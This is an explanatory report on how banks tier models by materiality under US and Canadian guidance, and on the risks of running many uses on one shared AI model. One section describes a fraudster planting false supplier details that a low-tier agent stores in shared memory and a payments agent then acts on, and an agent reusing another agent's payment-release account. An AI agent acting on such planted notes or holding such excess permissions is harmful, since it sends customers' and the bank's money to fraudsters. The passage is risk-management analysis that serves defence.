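# Materiality Tiers in Bank Model Risk Management and AI Models Shared Across Them

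## How banks grade models by materiality

Banks use materiality tiering to decide how closely to check each model, based on how much depends on it. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, the value of a derivative, or the likelihood that a payment belongs to a money-laundering scheme. A large bank has hundreds of models and sometimes thousands, far too many for its reviewers to examine them all closely, so it sorts them into a few tiers. A model that sets loan approvals goes in a high tier and gets a full independent review, while one that picks addresses for a mailing goes in a low tier and gets much less scrutiny.

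Banks developed this practice for models built for a particular job. They now also use general-purpose AI models, and the same model can draft marketing copy and summarize loan applications without being rebuilt. There is no settled view on which tier such a model belongs in. Much of the disagreement stems from details of ordinary tiering: what a bank grades, which facts determine the grade, and what the grade affects.

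### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it shares with two other US banking agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition is narrower than most people's and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. For example, a system that estimates how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent counts as a model, but a rule that blocks every payment above $5,000 doesn't.

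Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. *Model risk tiering*, by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, gives the example of AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm that concealed an error in a model. The firm paid $217 million in restitution to clients and a $25 million fine, and then lost most of the assets it managed. Misuse is harder to spot because the model itself may be sound. For example, a bank might fit a default model to salaried borrowers, and a branch might then apply it to the self-employed. A reviewer has to check how people use the output to find that fault, because it doesn't appear in the equations.

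(The agencies' own wording has shifted a little here. In 2011 they defined model risk by its "adverse consequences"; since 2026 the phrase is "adverse financial consequences". They give no reason for the added word. On a narrow reading, harm to a customer now counts only so far as it costs the bank money.)

The main defense against model risk is validation, an independent check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. Validators assess whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. Models also need monitoring while in use, because one that worked last year may not work after a recession or a change of product. The agencies want reviewers to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find problems, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get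 changes made. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank can't wait, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

### Why banks ration review

All of this takes skilled people and a lot of time. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, who wrote as consultants and former bank supervisors, describe one bank whose large validation unit held every model to a single high standard. The unit fell behind, and the late validations interfered with the bank's business. To reduce its workload, the unit tried to stop covering all non-statistical models. These included judgment-based models used for anti-money-laundering work and stress testing (estimating losses in a hypothetical crisis), and supervisors objected. Kiritz and colleagues suspect that the single standard also led staff to leave low-risk models unreported, because reporting one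 meant a full review.

Firms have reportedly made the opposite mistake too, giving simple models light treatment even though a great deal depended on them. If reviewers had ranked models only by how hard they were to understand, they would have kept missing these simple models. To catch them, reviewers had to consider the consequences of each model's use.

The evidence is anecdotal. Kiritz and colleagues draw on their own practice and write of "most firms" and "a few firms" rather than giving survey counts. Still, their explanation of why tiers exist is hard to fault. If review capacity is scarce and a bank doesn't deliberately ration it, delays will limit which models get reviewed.

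### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Formal US guidance on model risk began in 2000 with a bulletin on validation from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued a much fuller document, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year and yearly board approval of the bank's model risk policies, and it raised the idea of tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. It gave much less detail on materiality, meaning how much depends on a model. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that SR 11-7 called materiality an "important consideration" but offered no framework for assessing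 it. SR 11-7 also didn't mention tiers. Banks developed them on their own because supervisors expected some coverage of every model and the inventories (the registers in which banks list their models) kept growing.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on the subject, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The new guidance drops the yearly review and the specific duties for boards, and instead sets out reasoning that a bank can use to reach its own conclusions.

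### How SR 26-2 gets from a model to its risk

A bank starts with a model's exposure, which is how much the bank relies on the model's output in its business decisions. Exposure tends to rise with the size of what the model affects, so a bank can often measure it, for example by the dollar value of the loan portfolio the model covers.

The bank also has to judge what the model is for and how important that purpose is. The agencies consider models generally riskier than others when they help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

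A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose, and either can be enough to raise it. The Federal Reserve text calls for more rigorous oversight of models that reach higher materiality "either through model exposure or purpose". A model that covers a small portfolio can therefore be highly material if a regulatory requirement depends on it.

Banks consider a model's inherent risk only after its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and limits of its data. The overall size of the model risk reflects inherent risk "in the context of" materiality. The agencies don't specify a formula for combining the two, a number of tiers, or cut-off points. For example, a complex machine-learning model that forecasts demand in the staff canteen has a lot of inherent risk, but almost nothing depends on it. A three-variable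 regression that sets the bank's reserve for bad loans has little inherent risk, but an error in it could misstate the accounts.

The agencies treat any use of a model beyond its original one as a source of added risk, and they advise banks to consider a fresh analysis of the new use before extending the model to it. They also want banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk covers dependencies among models, their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods, and anything else that could cause several models to err at once. People disagree about how much this requires of a bank that relies on one AI model for all its uses.

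A bank may grade a model as immaterial, the lowest rating. It may then need only to keep a record that the model exists, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material. The last task is easy to overlook, but it is necessary because the rating depends on how people currently use the model and no longer holds once they use it for something bigger.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They expect it to matter to smaller banks only where their models are unusually numerous or complex, or their business goes beyond ordinary community banking. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management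 of model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell expect the statement on non-compliance to make banks more confident about departing from the guidance when they have a sound reason. In practice, each bank is left to design its own tiers.

### From factors to a grade

Banks mostly build their tiers with one of two tools. The simpler is a decision tree. In one that Kiritz and colleagues reproduce, the first question is whether the model measures risk, price or value. If it doesn't, it goes in the low tier. If it does, the next question is whether the bank uses it for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting. Models with those uses are then rated high or medium, and the rest medium or low, depending on whether their exposure passes a dollar threshold.

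Scorecards are more common. A scorecard gives points for several factors, weights them and adds them up. Many firms think about these factors the way a lender thinks about a loan. The chance that the model fails corresponds to the chance that the borrower defaults, and the damage from a failure corresponds to the lender's loss.

The example below scores an imaginary model that estimates default risk on small-business loans. The bands and the first three weights are invented, but the last line and the tier thresholds (50 points for medium, 80 for high) follow a sample scorecard by Kiritz and colleagues.

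| Factor and weight | What the bank records | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, 40 | Loan portfolio in the third of four size bands | 3/4 × 40 | 30 |
| Purpose, 20 | Output feeds regulatory or financial reports | 1 × 20 | 20 |
| Complexity, 30 | Second of three bands | 2/3 × 30 | 20 |
| Operation, 10 | Runs outside centrally controlled IT systems; second of four bands for number of users | (1 × 50% + 2/4 × 50%) × 10 | 7.5 |
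| Total | | | 77.5 |

At 77.5 points, the model is in the medium tier. If the loan portfolio grows into the top size band, exposure contributes 40 points, the total rises to 87.5 and the model moves to the high tier with no change to its code. If the bank instead used the model only to choose businesses for a mailing, with exposure in the lowest band and no reporting purpose, the total would be 37.5, which is in the low tier. Sixty of the 100 points on this card depend on what the bank does with the model. Many real tools similarly put more weight on a model's use than on its design.

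When a bank adds up points, a low score on one factor can hide a critical answer on another. The "either exposure or purpose" test in SR 26-2 avoids this problem, while banks that use points address it with overrides. On the sample scorecard, one model's 59 points would put it in the middle tier, but it goes to the top tier automatically because the bank uses it in capital stress tests. The head of model risk can also add points by hand, and at some firms can only move a model to a higher tier, never a lower one.

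The scores are less exact than they look because risk managers choose the weights largely by judgment, see how the models rank, and adjust the weights until the results match what experienced staff would expect. Kiritz and colleagues acknowledge this and advise banks to pay attention to the tier but distrust the score used to assign it. They describe the tools as a way to apply judgment consistently, which is a more modest aim than measuring risk.

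They also treat tiers as relative to the rest of the bank's inventory. As a rule of thumb, a tier with less than about 10% of the models is too narrow to be useful, and a higher tier with more than about 30–40% is too broad to tell models apart. A bank that first puts most of its models in the top tier should usually recalibrate. They make an exception for a bank where very few models serve many applications. This exception fits a bank that relies on one or two language models well, though they probably did not have language models in mind.

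Kiritz and colleagues also say that tiers should rest on "inherent" risk, but they use the term more broadly than the agencies do. They mean all the risk that exists before any controls, including the risk that comes from how the bank uses the model. Canada's Guideline E-23 uses the term in a similarly broad sense. Kiritz and colleagues leave controls out to avoid circularity. If weak oversight raised a model's tier, the higher tier would bring stronger oversight, which would lower the tier at the next review, and the model would keep moving between tiers.

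### What the tier controls

A model's tier determines how much validation it gets. For a high-tier model, validators might go through the development data, test the model against past outcomes, compare it with a rival model and check how much its estimates change when the inputs change. For a low-tier model, they might run one of these tests or just read its documents. The tier also determines how soon validators get to the model when there is a queue, and how often they repeat the validation.

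Higher-tier models also require more frequent and wider-ranging monitoring reports. They need more documentation too, so developers often ask for a provisional tier before they start work to find out how much they will have to write. Approval depends on the tier as well. For example, a bank might let a business manager approve a low-tier model but send a high-tier one to a senior risk committee.

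A mistake in the tier is therefore worse than a mistake in most other inventory entries. A model wrongly placed in the low tier gets a limited review, which is less likely to reveal the error. Under SR 11-7, the yearly review offered some protection because most firms reconsidered the tier at the same time. SR 26-2 sets no schedule, so a bank that drops the yearly check needs another way to notice when a model is being used for new purposes.

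Banks also differ in whether they grade a model as a whole or grade each of its uses. A use case, or simply a use, is one defined task for which a bank employs a model, with its own users, data and consequences. Most firms give each model a single tier that takes all its uses into account, so a model with more uses is more likely to get a high tier. Others grade each pairing of a model and a use as though it were a separate model, so one model can hold several tiers. These firms often let the highest of those tiers set the requirements for the model. Kiritz and colleagues don't prefer either approach. They think grading pairs makes sense if a bank validates each use separately, and a single tier makes sense if one validation covers them all.

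### Where generative AI and agents stand

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is an AI model that can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each. It is usually a large language model that the bank buys from a supplier. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text or estimates. For example, it might look up a customer's file, fill in a form and send a payment.

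SR 26-2 does not cover general-purpose models that are generative. In its third footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Other kinds of AI are still covered, so a machine-learning model that only predicts defaults is treated the same as an older statistical one. Even without the footnote, language models would have fit the guidance awkwardly, because its definition of a model requires a quantitative estimate. A credit score from a language model would meet that requirement, but a paragraph of marketing copy from the same model would not.

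Under the footnote that sets out the exclusion, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell read this as keeping generative and agentic AI under the expectations that apply to banks in general. Banks may grade these systems by exposure, purpose and inherent risk, and it seems natural that many would, but SR 26-2 doesn't explain how to do so for a system with no single purpose.

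The agencies said in April 2026 that they would ask the industry about this. According to the OCC bulletin, they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July the consultancy note CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. As of early December there is no public sign that the agencies have issued it, which falls short of proof that they haven't. (A similar-sounding document, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is an earlier exercise from March 2021.)

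*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), but it sets no new requirements for banks.

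## What changes when one model serves many uses

Some large banks already run a wide range of work on one AI platform. At the Spanish bank BBVA, more than 100,000 employees use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for companies, according to a customer story by its supplier, OpenAI (2026). BBVA started in 2024 with 3,000 employees. Its staff have since made more than 20,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and they use about 4,000 of these often. One, which BBVA also describes on its own website, helps credit analysts by pulling facts about a company from its annual reports and press coverage. Another, in Mexico, analyzes customers' answers to survey questions. Mistakes by the credit tool can do more harm, because the bank may lend to a company that can't repay if the tool misses a warning in the accounts, whereas missing a theme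 in the survey answers means the bank knows slightly less about its customers.

BNY, a US bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions, built its own platform, called Eliza. In a second customer story, OpenAI (2025) counted more than 125 live uses on it, from answering staff questions about benefits to checking payment instructions. Boards at BNY examine new uses, and a senior council evaluates those that are novel or could have a large effect. BNY now reports over 400 AI solutions, but that count includes predictive analytics and anomaly detection, much of which probably doesn't involve a language model.

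OpenAI's customer stories are marketing, so their figures for time saved deserve some suspicion. There is less reason to doubt the lists of tasks.

### An example bank

A hypothetical bank licenses one language model and has 50 uses for it. The bank assigns a materiality tier to each use separately.

| Tier | Number of uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | Summarizing meetings; drafting marketing copy |
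| Medium | 8 | Sorting customer complaints |
| High | 2 | Drafting credit memos for business loans; an agent that releases or holds payments |

Loan officers read a credit memo before they decide whether to lend. All of these grades look reasonable on the tests of exposure and purpose. An error in a marketing draft does little harm because an employee will rewrite the draft anyway, while a wrong credit memo or a wrongly released payment can cost a lot of money.

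Real platforms are often less uniform than the example bank's. JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) reports that the bank's LLM Suite platform had 200,000 users after eight months. The bank put a software layer between its applications and the models so that it could offer several models. "We don't want to architect ourselves around one particular model," its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. Eliza also gives BNY's staff a choice of models. Spreading uses over several models should weaken the links between those uses, so the example bank is close to the worst case for sharing.

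Even if the example bank has graded all 50 uses correctly, it can still misjudge its risk in five ways, two of which are matters of arithmetic.

### One defect in several uses

Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the new version sometimes reads figures in brackets as positive. Accountants put losses in brackets, so a credit memo now shows a borrower's loss as a profit. The payments agent makes the same mistake with a reversed invoice and releases money that the bank should have held.

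Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one defect makes several things fail together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, Rausand and Lundteigen split the cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, here the supplier's update. The coupling factor is what exposes several items to that fault, here both uses' reliance on the same model. Their list of typical coupling factors includes "same software".

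The effect on the bank's risk can be large. Suppose two high-tier uses each have a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%, which is about once in 2,500 years.

Suppose half of each use's risk comes from the shared model. Each year there is a 1% chance of a defect that makes both uses fail, and each use also has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that both fail in the same year is then about 1.01%, with 1% from the shared defect and roughly 0.01% (1% × 1%) from two separate failures. That is about once in 99 years, or some 25 times as often as if the two uses failed independently (2% × 2% = 0.04%).

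Each use's risk is still about 2%, so a reviewer who examines either use alone has no reason to change its grade. The chance that at least one of them fails drops from 3.96% to 2.97%, because the two uses now fail in the same year more often.

This calculation is a simple form of the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen credit to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Beta (β) is the share of an item's failures that come from a common cause. If *p* is the yearly chance that one use fails, the chance that both fail is about

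β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

where the first term is the shared defect and the second is coincidence. (The original model works with failure rates, but for chances this small the difference hardly matters.) The result depends heavily on β:

| Share of risk from a common cause (β) | Chance that both uses fail in a year | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 1.5 |
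| 10% | 0.23% | 5.8 |
| 30% | 0.62% | 15 |
| 50% | 1.01% | 25 |
| 100% | 2% | 50 |

A value of 50% is very high for industrial hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that produces values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units in a safety system and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and valves. An older checklist, from 1987, gives a maximum of 30%, for a design with the worst possible answer to every question.

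Those values may not suit a bank. They describe physically separate devices, which engineers often try to keep apart, whereas two uses of one language model run on identical software. That argues for a higher β. But each use also has its own instructions, data and human checks, and many failures will start in these and affect only that use, which argues for a lower β. The multiple is still close to six at 10%, so the bank has a problem even if it doesn't accept the 50% figure.

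Another limitation is that the model assumes a common cause makes every item in the group fail. That is tolerable for two uses that both read financial figures, but too pessimistic for all 50, since an AI model that misreads brackets can still write a decent slogan.

A 25-fold rise in joint failures also doesn't mean a 25-fold rise in harm, because the average number of failures stays about the same. In a chemical plant, engineers often install two sensors so that one can cover for the other, and losing both can mean losing the protection altogether. The credit memos and the payments agent don't back each other up. For the bank, the difference is that both losses arrive together and switching off the faulty model stops both jobs.

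Assigning a tier to each use does not record any of this. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but it describes a kind of record that would help. In the Federal Reserve text, an effective inventory holds enough information for a bank to understand its model risks "at the individual and aggregate levels". A list of 50 uses and their tiers would not meet that standard unless it also showed that all 50 uses run on the same model.

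### Small losses that arrive together

The low-tier uses raise a similar problem, and here the tiers are more likely to mislead because each use gets so little review. Suppose a failure in any of the 40 could cost the bank $50,000, and the bank treats an exposure below $1 million as small. Each use is far below that threshold, but if all 40 fail together, the bank could lose $2 million, twice the threshold.

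If each low-tier use has the same 2% yearly chance of failure as before, the bank loses $40,000 in an average year (40 × 2% × $50,000). If the uses fail independently, the bank will practically never lose $1 million in one year, because that would take 20 separate failures. If instead half of the risk comes from a defect that hits every use, the average loss is still about $40,000, but roughly one year in a hundred brings a loss of $2 million. A manager who looked only at average losses would miss this difference.

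The error comes from comparing each use with the materiality threshold separately. Banks that give a model a single tier for all its uses are less likely to make this error.

Losses can also pile up inside a single use. Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). One badly handled email is usually a minor matter. If one in a thousand went wrong, though, that would be 120 a day, and a bank that judged exposure by the cost of a typical mistake would miss it. (Anthropic also says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers. A defect in one of its models could therefore reach several banks at once, which no bank's own tiers would capture.)

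The example bank's numbers are all invented, so they show only what could happen. A real bank would need to measure how often uses of the same model fail together.

### Low-tier output in a high-tier decision

The owner of a haulage company mentions to a loan officer that the company's biggest customer might not renew its contract. The bank's meeting tool leaves the remark out of its notes. Two weeks later, a colleague pastes the notes into the tool that drafts credit memos. The memo describes the company's income as stable, and the people deciding on the loan have no reason to think otherwise.

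The error that affected the loan came from the meeting tool, which the bank had barely reviewed. The credit memo tool, which had received a full review, worked correctly from the input it had. The bank had graded meeting summaries as low tier on the assumption that no important decision would depend on them. That assumption became false when the colleague pasted a page of text, but neither tool's entry in the inventory changed.

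Rausand and Lundteigen would class this as a cascading failure, in which one item's failure causes the next to fail, and they treat it separately from common-cause failure. The distinction matters because running the two tools on different models would help against a shared defect but would not help with the loan officer's missing remark.

Banks have long dealt with chains of models, where one model's output feeds another, usually through a purpose-built data connection that a validator can trace. Pasted text leaves no such connection. A thorough validator might still catch the error by asking where the text in credit memos comes from, or a careful analyst might catch it by checking the notes against memory.

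Both real banks encourage staff to build on each other's tools. OpenAI says that one team's agent at BNY often becomes "another's foundation", and BNY describes Eliza as a set of reusable capabilities. BBVA has an internal library where any user can find about 1,000 assistants that the bank considers relevant to the whole organization. Sharing tools saves people from solving the same problem twice, but the team that built a tool, and knew what it was good enough for, may not know who relies on it now.

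### Uses that outgrow their grade

Suppose the example bank's marketing team has a low-tier assistant that polishes promotional emails. A manager in another department starts using it for letters to customers who have fallen behind on their loans, and within six months it is drafting hundreds of these letters a week. A mistake in one can now mislead a customer about a debt and may break the law, but the inventory still lists the assistant as a marketing tool.

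Traditional models can also drift into new uses, but this usually takes some work. Someone has to find data, change code or ask the IT department for a connection, and any of those steps gives the risk team a chance to notice. An employee can put a language model to a new use just by typing a different request.

A use can also become more consequential while the task stays the same. When the bank introduced its complaint sorter, staff reread every complaint to check that it had gone to the right team. After a few months of good results, they stopped. The bank now relies on the sorter far more than it did when it set the medium tier, and reliance is a large part of exposure. Sometimes this change is deliberate. Sarthak Pattanaik, BNY's chief data and AI officer, told OpenAI that human operators were once the first to handle certain tasks and now train the AI systems that do them.

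Growth on this scale is hard to track. CIO Dive reported that BNY had 117 AI solutions in production at the end of September 2025, 75% more than three months earlier. BNY at first let employees build agents only for their own use, and later allowed certain teams to share them with up to ten colleagues. That limit seems useful because it restricts how far a tool's use can spread unnoticed. BBVA has about 4,000 frequently used assistants, and even a 15-minute check of each one every year for changes in use would take about 1,000 hours.

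### Shared tools, memory and access

Agents add a kind of sharing that has little to do with the model itself. Several agents can use the same tools, account or memory (a store of notes that an agent writes during one task and reads during another).

BNY's "digital employees" show how far this can go. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) describes each as potentially a bundle of agents, with its own login and email address that let it work in the bank's systems much as a person would. Their jobs include validating payments and repairing code.

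At the example bank, the payments agent has an account that can release money. Suppose a developer builds a small agent that tells staff whether an invoice has been paid. Getting a new account approved takes weeks, so the developer has the new agent use the payments agent's account. The bank puts the new agent in the low tier because it only needs to look things up. That tier doesn't account for the agent's permissions, which let it release payments and determine how much damage it could do.

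A shared memory can let a fraudster reach a high-tier agent through a low-tier one, even when every agent has the right permissions. The fraudster might email the bank, pretending to be a supplier and giving new account details. A low-tier agent that the bank barely reviewed summarizes the inbox and saves the details as a note. The high-tier payments agent later finds the note, treats it as fact and sends the money to the fraudster.

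Neither case requires a defect in the language model the two agents share. The bank could run each agent on a different supplier's model and still lose the money. A bank that decides to grade what its uses have in common would therefore have to assess shared accounts, tools and stores of information as well as the model.

Separate accounts with narrow permissions are the obvious defense, and BNY appears to use something like them. OpenAI describes BNY's digital employees as having their own identities and access controls, and Eliza applies the same permission and security standards to every model and tool. That should prevent a shortcut like the developer's. But the permission system then becomes another shared component, and a mistake in its settings could affect every agent on the platform.

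## The case for grading each use on its own

People who favor grading each use separately start from the fact that a language model does no harm to a bank until someone acts on its output. Suppose the example bank's model describes a bakery chain as "growing fast" when the chain's sales are flat. In a draft article for the bank's website, the worst result is a flattering article. In a credit memo, the phrase could help the chain get a loan that it can't repay. The model and the error are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who studied only those couldn't tell that the error matters only in the memo.

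Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. A bank's own reviewers also have to choose where to spend their time.

### Where review pays off

Suppose a full validation takes 300 hours and costs the bank $30,000. Each of the example bank's low-tier uses has a 2% yearly chance of a failure that would cost $50,000, so the average loss per use is $1,000 a year. Even a validation that removed all of this risk would take 30 years to pay for itself.

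By contrast, if a serious failure in the tool that drafts credit memos would cost $10 million, the same 2% chance gives an average loss of $200,000 a year. A $30,000 review then pays for itself within a year if it removes 15% of the risk. Full reviews of all 40 low-tier uses would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people's work for a year. The bank could instead spend that time on the two uses that can do serious damage.

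(These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk that many uses fail together, which gives a bank that cares about its worst year a reason to spend more.)

Validators also need to know what a general-purpose model will be used for before they can say what counts as a mistake or set a pass mark. Inventiveness helps with slogans but is a fault in a credit memo. A summary that omits a tenth of a document's points may be fine for a routine meeting but useless for a loan contract.

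A review of a single use is also likely to lead to changes the bank can make. The bank can't rebuild a model it licenses from a supplier, but for each use it can rewrite the instructions, limit which documents the model reads, require an employee to approve each output, or remove an agent's access to the payment system.

Heavy review of harmless uses may also discourage employees from reporting them, as Kiritz and colleagues suspected had happened at one bank. An employee who faces a 300-hour review for using a language model to polish emails might use it without telling anyone.

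### How Canada rates models

Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has put much of this reasoning into guidance that, unlike SR 26-2, covers generative AI. OSFI published the final version of *Guideline E-23* (2025) on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The 2017 version applied only to institutions that take deposits, but the new one applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks.

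OSFI defines a model as a method, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. The results don't have to be numbers, so a paragraph of marketing copy can count as a result. Firms complained that this definition was too broad, but OSFI kept it broad on purpose and relies on risk ratings to keep the work in proportion to the risk.

A rating reflects the model's own weaknesses and the materiality of its effects. OSFI lists some factors that a bank can measure, such as the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers and the possible financial, operational or security impact. Other factors require judgment: the business purpose, the model's complexity or autonomy, the reliability of its input data, the effect on customers and the regulatory risk. Complexity is mostly a property of the model, but nearly all the other factors can change when the bank uses the same model for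 a different purpose.

The rating then serves the same purpose as a tier at a US bank. OSFI also expects banks to revisit the rating after a trigger event, such as a drop in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. The bank should therefore re-rate the assistant that moved from marketing emails to debt letters, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

Under E-23, banks may create a category for models with negligible risk and exempt them from most of the guideline's requirements. This exemption saves more work than any other part of the guideline, but OSFI requires the bank to have a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions. The bank must still keep a short record of each exempt model, with its name, use, rating, owner, developer and origin, but doesn't have to put the model in the full inventory.

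OSFI applies similar reasoning when one company supplies a model to another in the same group. A parent bank might rate a fraud model as minor because it covers a small part of the group's payments, even if a subsidiary relies on it for almost all of the subsidiary's payments. OSFI wants institutions to rate externally developed models on a standalone basis, because the parent's rating may not reflect the subsidiary's risk.

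None of this is quite an instruction to grade each use, and a bank could defend rating either the language model as a whole or each tool built on it. The guideline calls for a rating for "each model", and the full inventory has a field for a model's "approved uses", which suggests that one entry can cover several uses. But OSFI also describes a model as having three components: one for input data, one for processing, and one that presents results in a form useful to the business. On that description, the credit memo tool could be a model of its own, taking in company accounts and producing a memo. The marketing tool would be another, and the language model would be the processing component of both.

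### The question about ChatGPT

Canadian firms raised almost exactly this problem with their regulator, OSFI, when they commented on the 2023 draft of *Guideline E-23*. They asked whether they could exclude low-risk or no-risk uses of a generative model, such as summarizing documents or writing marketing emails with ChatGPT, from the requirements for critical or high-risk models. OSFI summarizes and answers the comments in the letter that accompanies the guideline.

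Without answering yes or no, OSFI replied that it had clarified how the guideline applies to AI, and that institutions could decide ratings for themselves based on "the application of the model within the organizational context".

That gives banks wide latitude to grade each use separately. A bank could rate a ChatGPT summary of a staff newsletter as negligible and a ChatGPT summary of a borrower's accounts as high, and cite the letter in support. But OSFI didn't promise to accept any particular rating, and "document summarization" covers both examples. A bank that exempted all summarization would be grading the technique, which is the mistake grading by use is meant to prevent.

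Firms also asked how far downstream they should look for risks, meaning the later effects of a model's output. OSFI removed the draft's explicit reference to downstream risks. Institutions should now use the model's risk rating to decide how much downstream impact is reasonable to consider.

This answer is circular. The rating is supposed to reflect the impact of a model's output, but the bank uses the rating to decide how thoroughly to look for that impact. Under OSFI's approach, the low tier of the example bank's meeting tool justifies only a brief check of how its output is used downstream, which would probably miss the credit memo into which a colleague pasted the notes. One way to avoid this is to check downstream uses once before setting the rating, and to let the rating determine only how often the bank checks again.

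Firms also asked whether a bank's model risk framework should cover what they called fourth-party models, which are suppliers' models inside other suppliers' products. For instance, the example bank might buy contract-checking software from a small company, and the software might run on another company's language model. OSFI made no specific change for this case. It replied that a review of a third-party model should include the model's inputs, "including feeder models", and that each institution must judge whether the risks are appropriate for its business.

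The bank can take account of the hidden language model when it grades the contract checker. But if the bank already licenses the same language model for its other 50 uses, the contract checker is the 51st, and nobody will see the connection unless the software company names its supplier and someone compares the two entries.

OSFI made no allowance for vendors that refuse to share documentation. Where a vendor's methods are secret, it expects controls that check whether the product gives an appropriate response. For a language model, that largely means testing its outputs on the bank's own tasks, which suits review by use. OSFI also declined to let firms put vendors' updates into service before validating them, although a bank may have an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific applications before validation is complete. If a bank has 50 uses of one model, a single update could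 prompt 50 reviews, most of them short but many repeating the same tests.

### What the OCC tells its examiners

In the United States, Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face up to the risks of the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 excludes. On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework, Bulletin 2026-54, that deals mainly with those systems. It refers to them as "super intelligence", or SI, which is the administration's term for AI of every kind. (The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human had reviewed and edited it.)

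The OCC told examiners to tailor their work to the materiality of the use case, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks don't have to assess themselves against the framework. It may still influence them, since banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

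Under the framework, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", roughly how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed to the system. The OCC contrasts these factors with technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

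The example departs from ordinary model tiering in two ways. First, an agent that follows fixed rules may not count as a model under SR 26-2, so a bank that graded only its models could miss it. Second, complexity accounted for 30 of the 100 points on the sample scorecard described earlier. The drafting model would be in the top complexity band and the payment agent in the bottom one, which would put the drafting model 20 points ahead regardless of what either is used for.

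Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a longer list of factors. A bank could consider a decision's consequences and whether it can be reversed, the impact on customers and finances, the system's autonomy, and the sensitivity of its data. The summary also lists explainability, provenance (where the system and its data came from), permission scope and interdependencies. The bank may assess each use before it goes live and again after a material change.

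The table applies some of these factors to the example bank. The tiers are the bank's own and do not come from the illustrative definitions in the OCC's framework.

| Use | What it can do without a person's approval | Can the bank undo a mistake? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting marketing copy | Nothing | Yes, until the bank publishes the copy | Low |
| Sorting complaints | Send a complaint to a team | Usually, but not if the bank misses a legal deadline | Medium |
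| Drafting credit memos | Nothing | Only until the bank pays out the loan | High |
| Answering questions about invoices, through the payments agent's account | Release payments, though nobody wants it to | Often not | High |
| Releasing or holding payments | Release payments | Often not | High |

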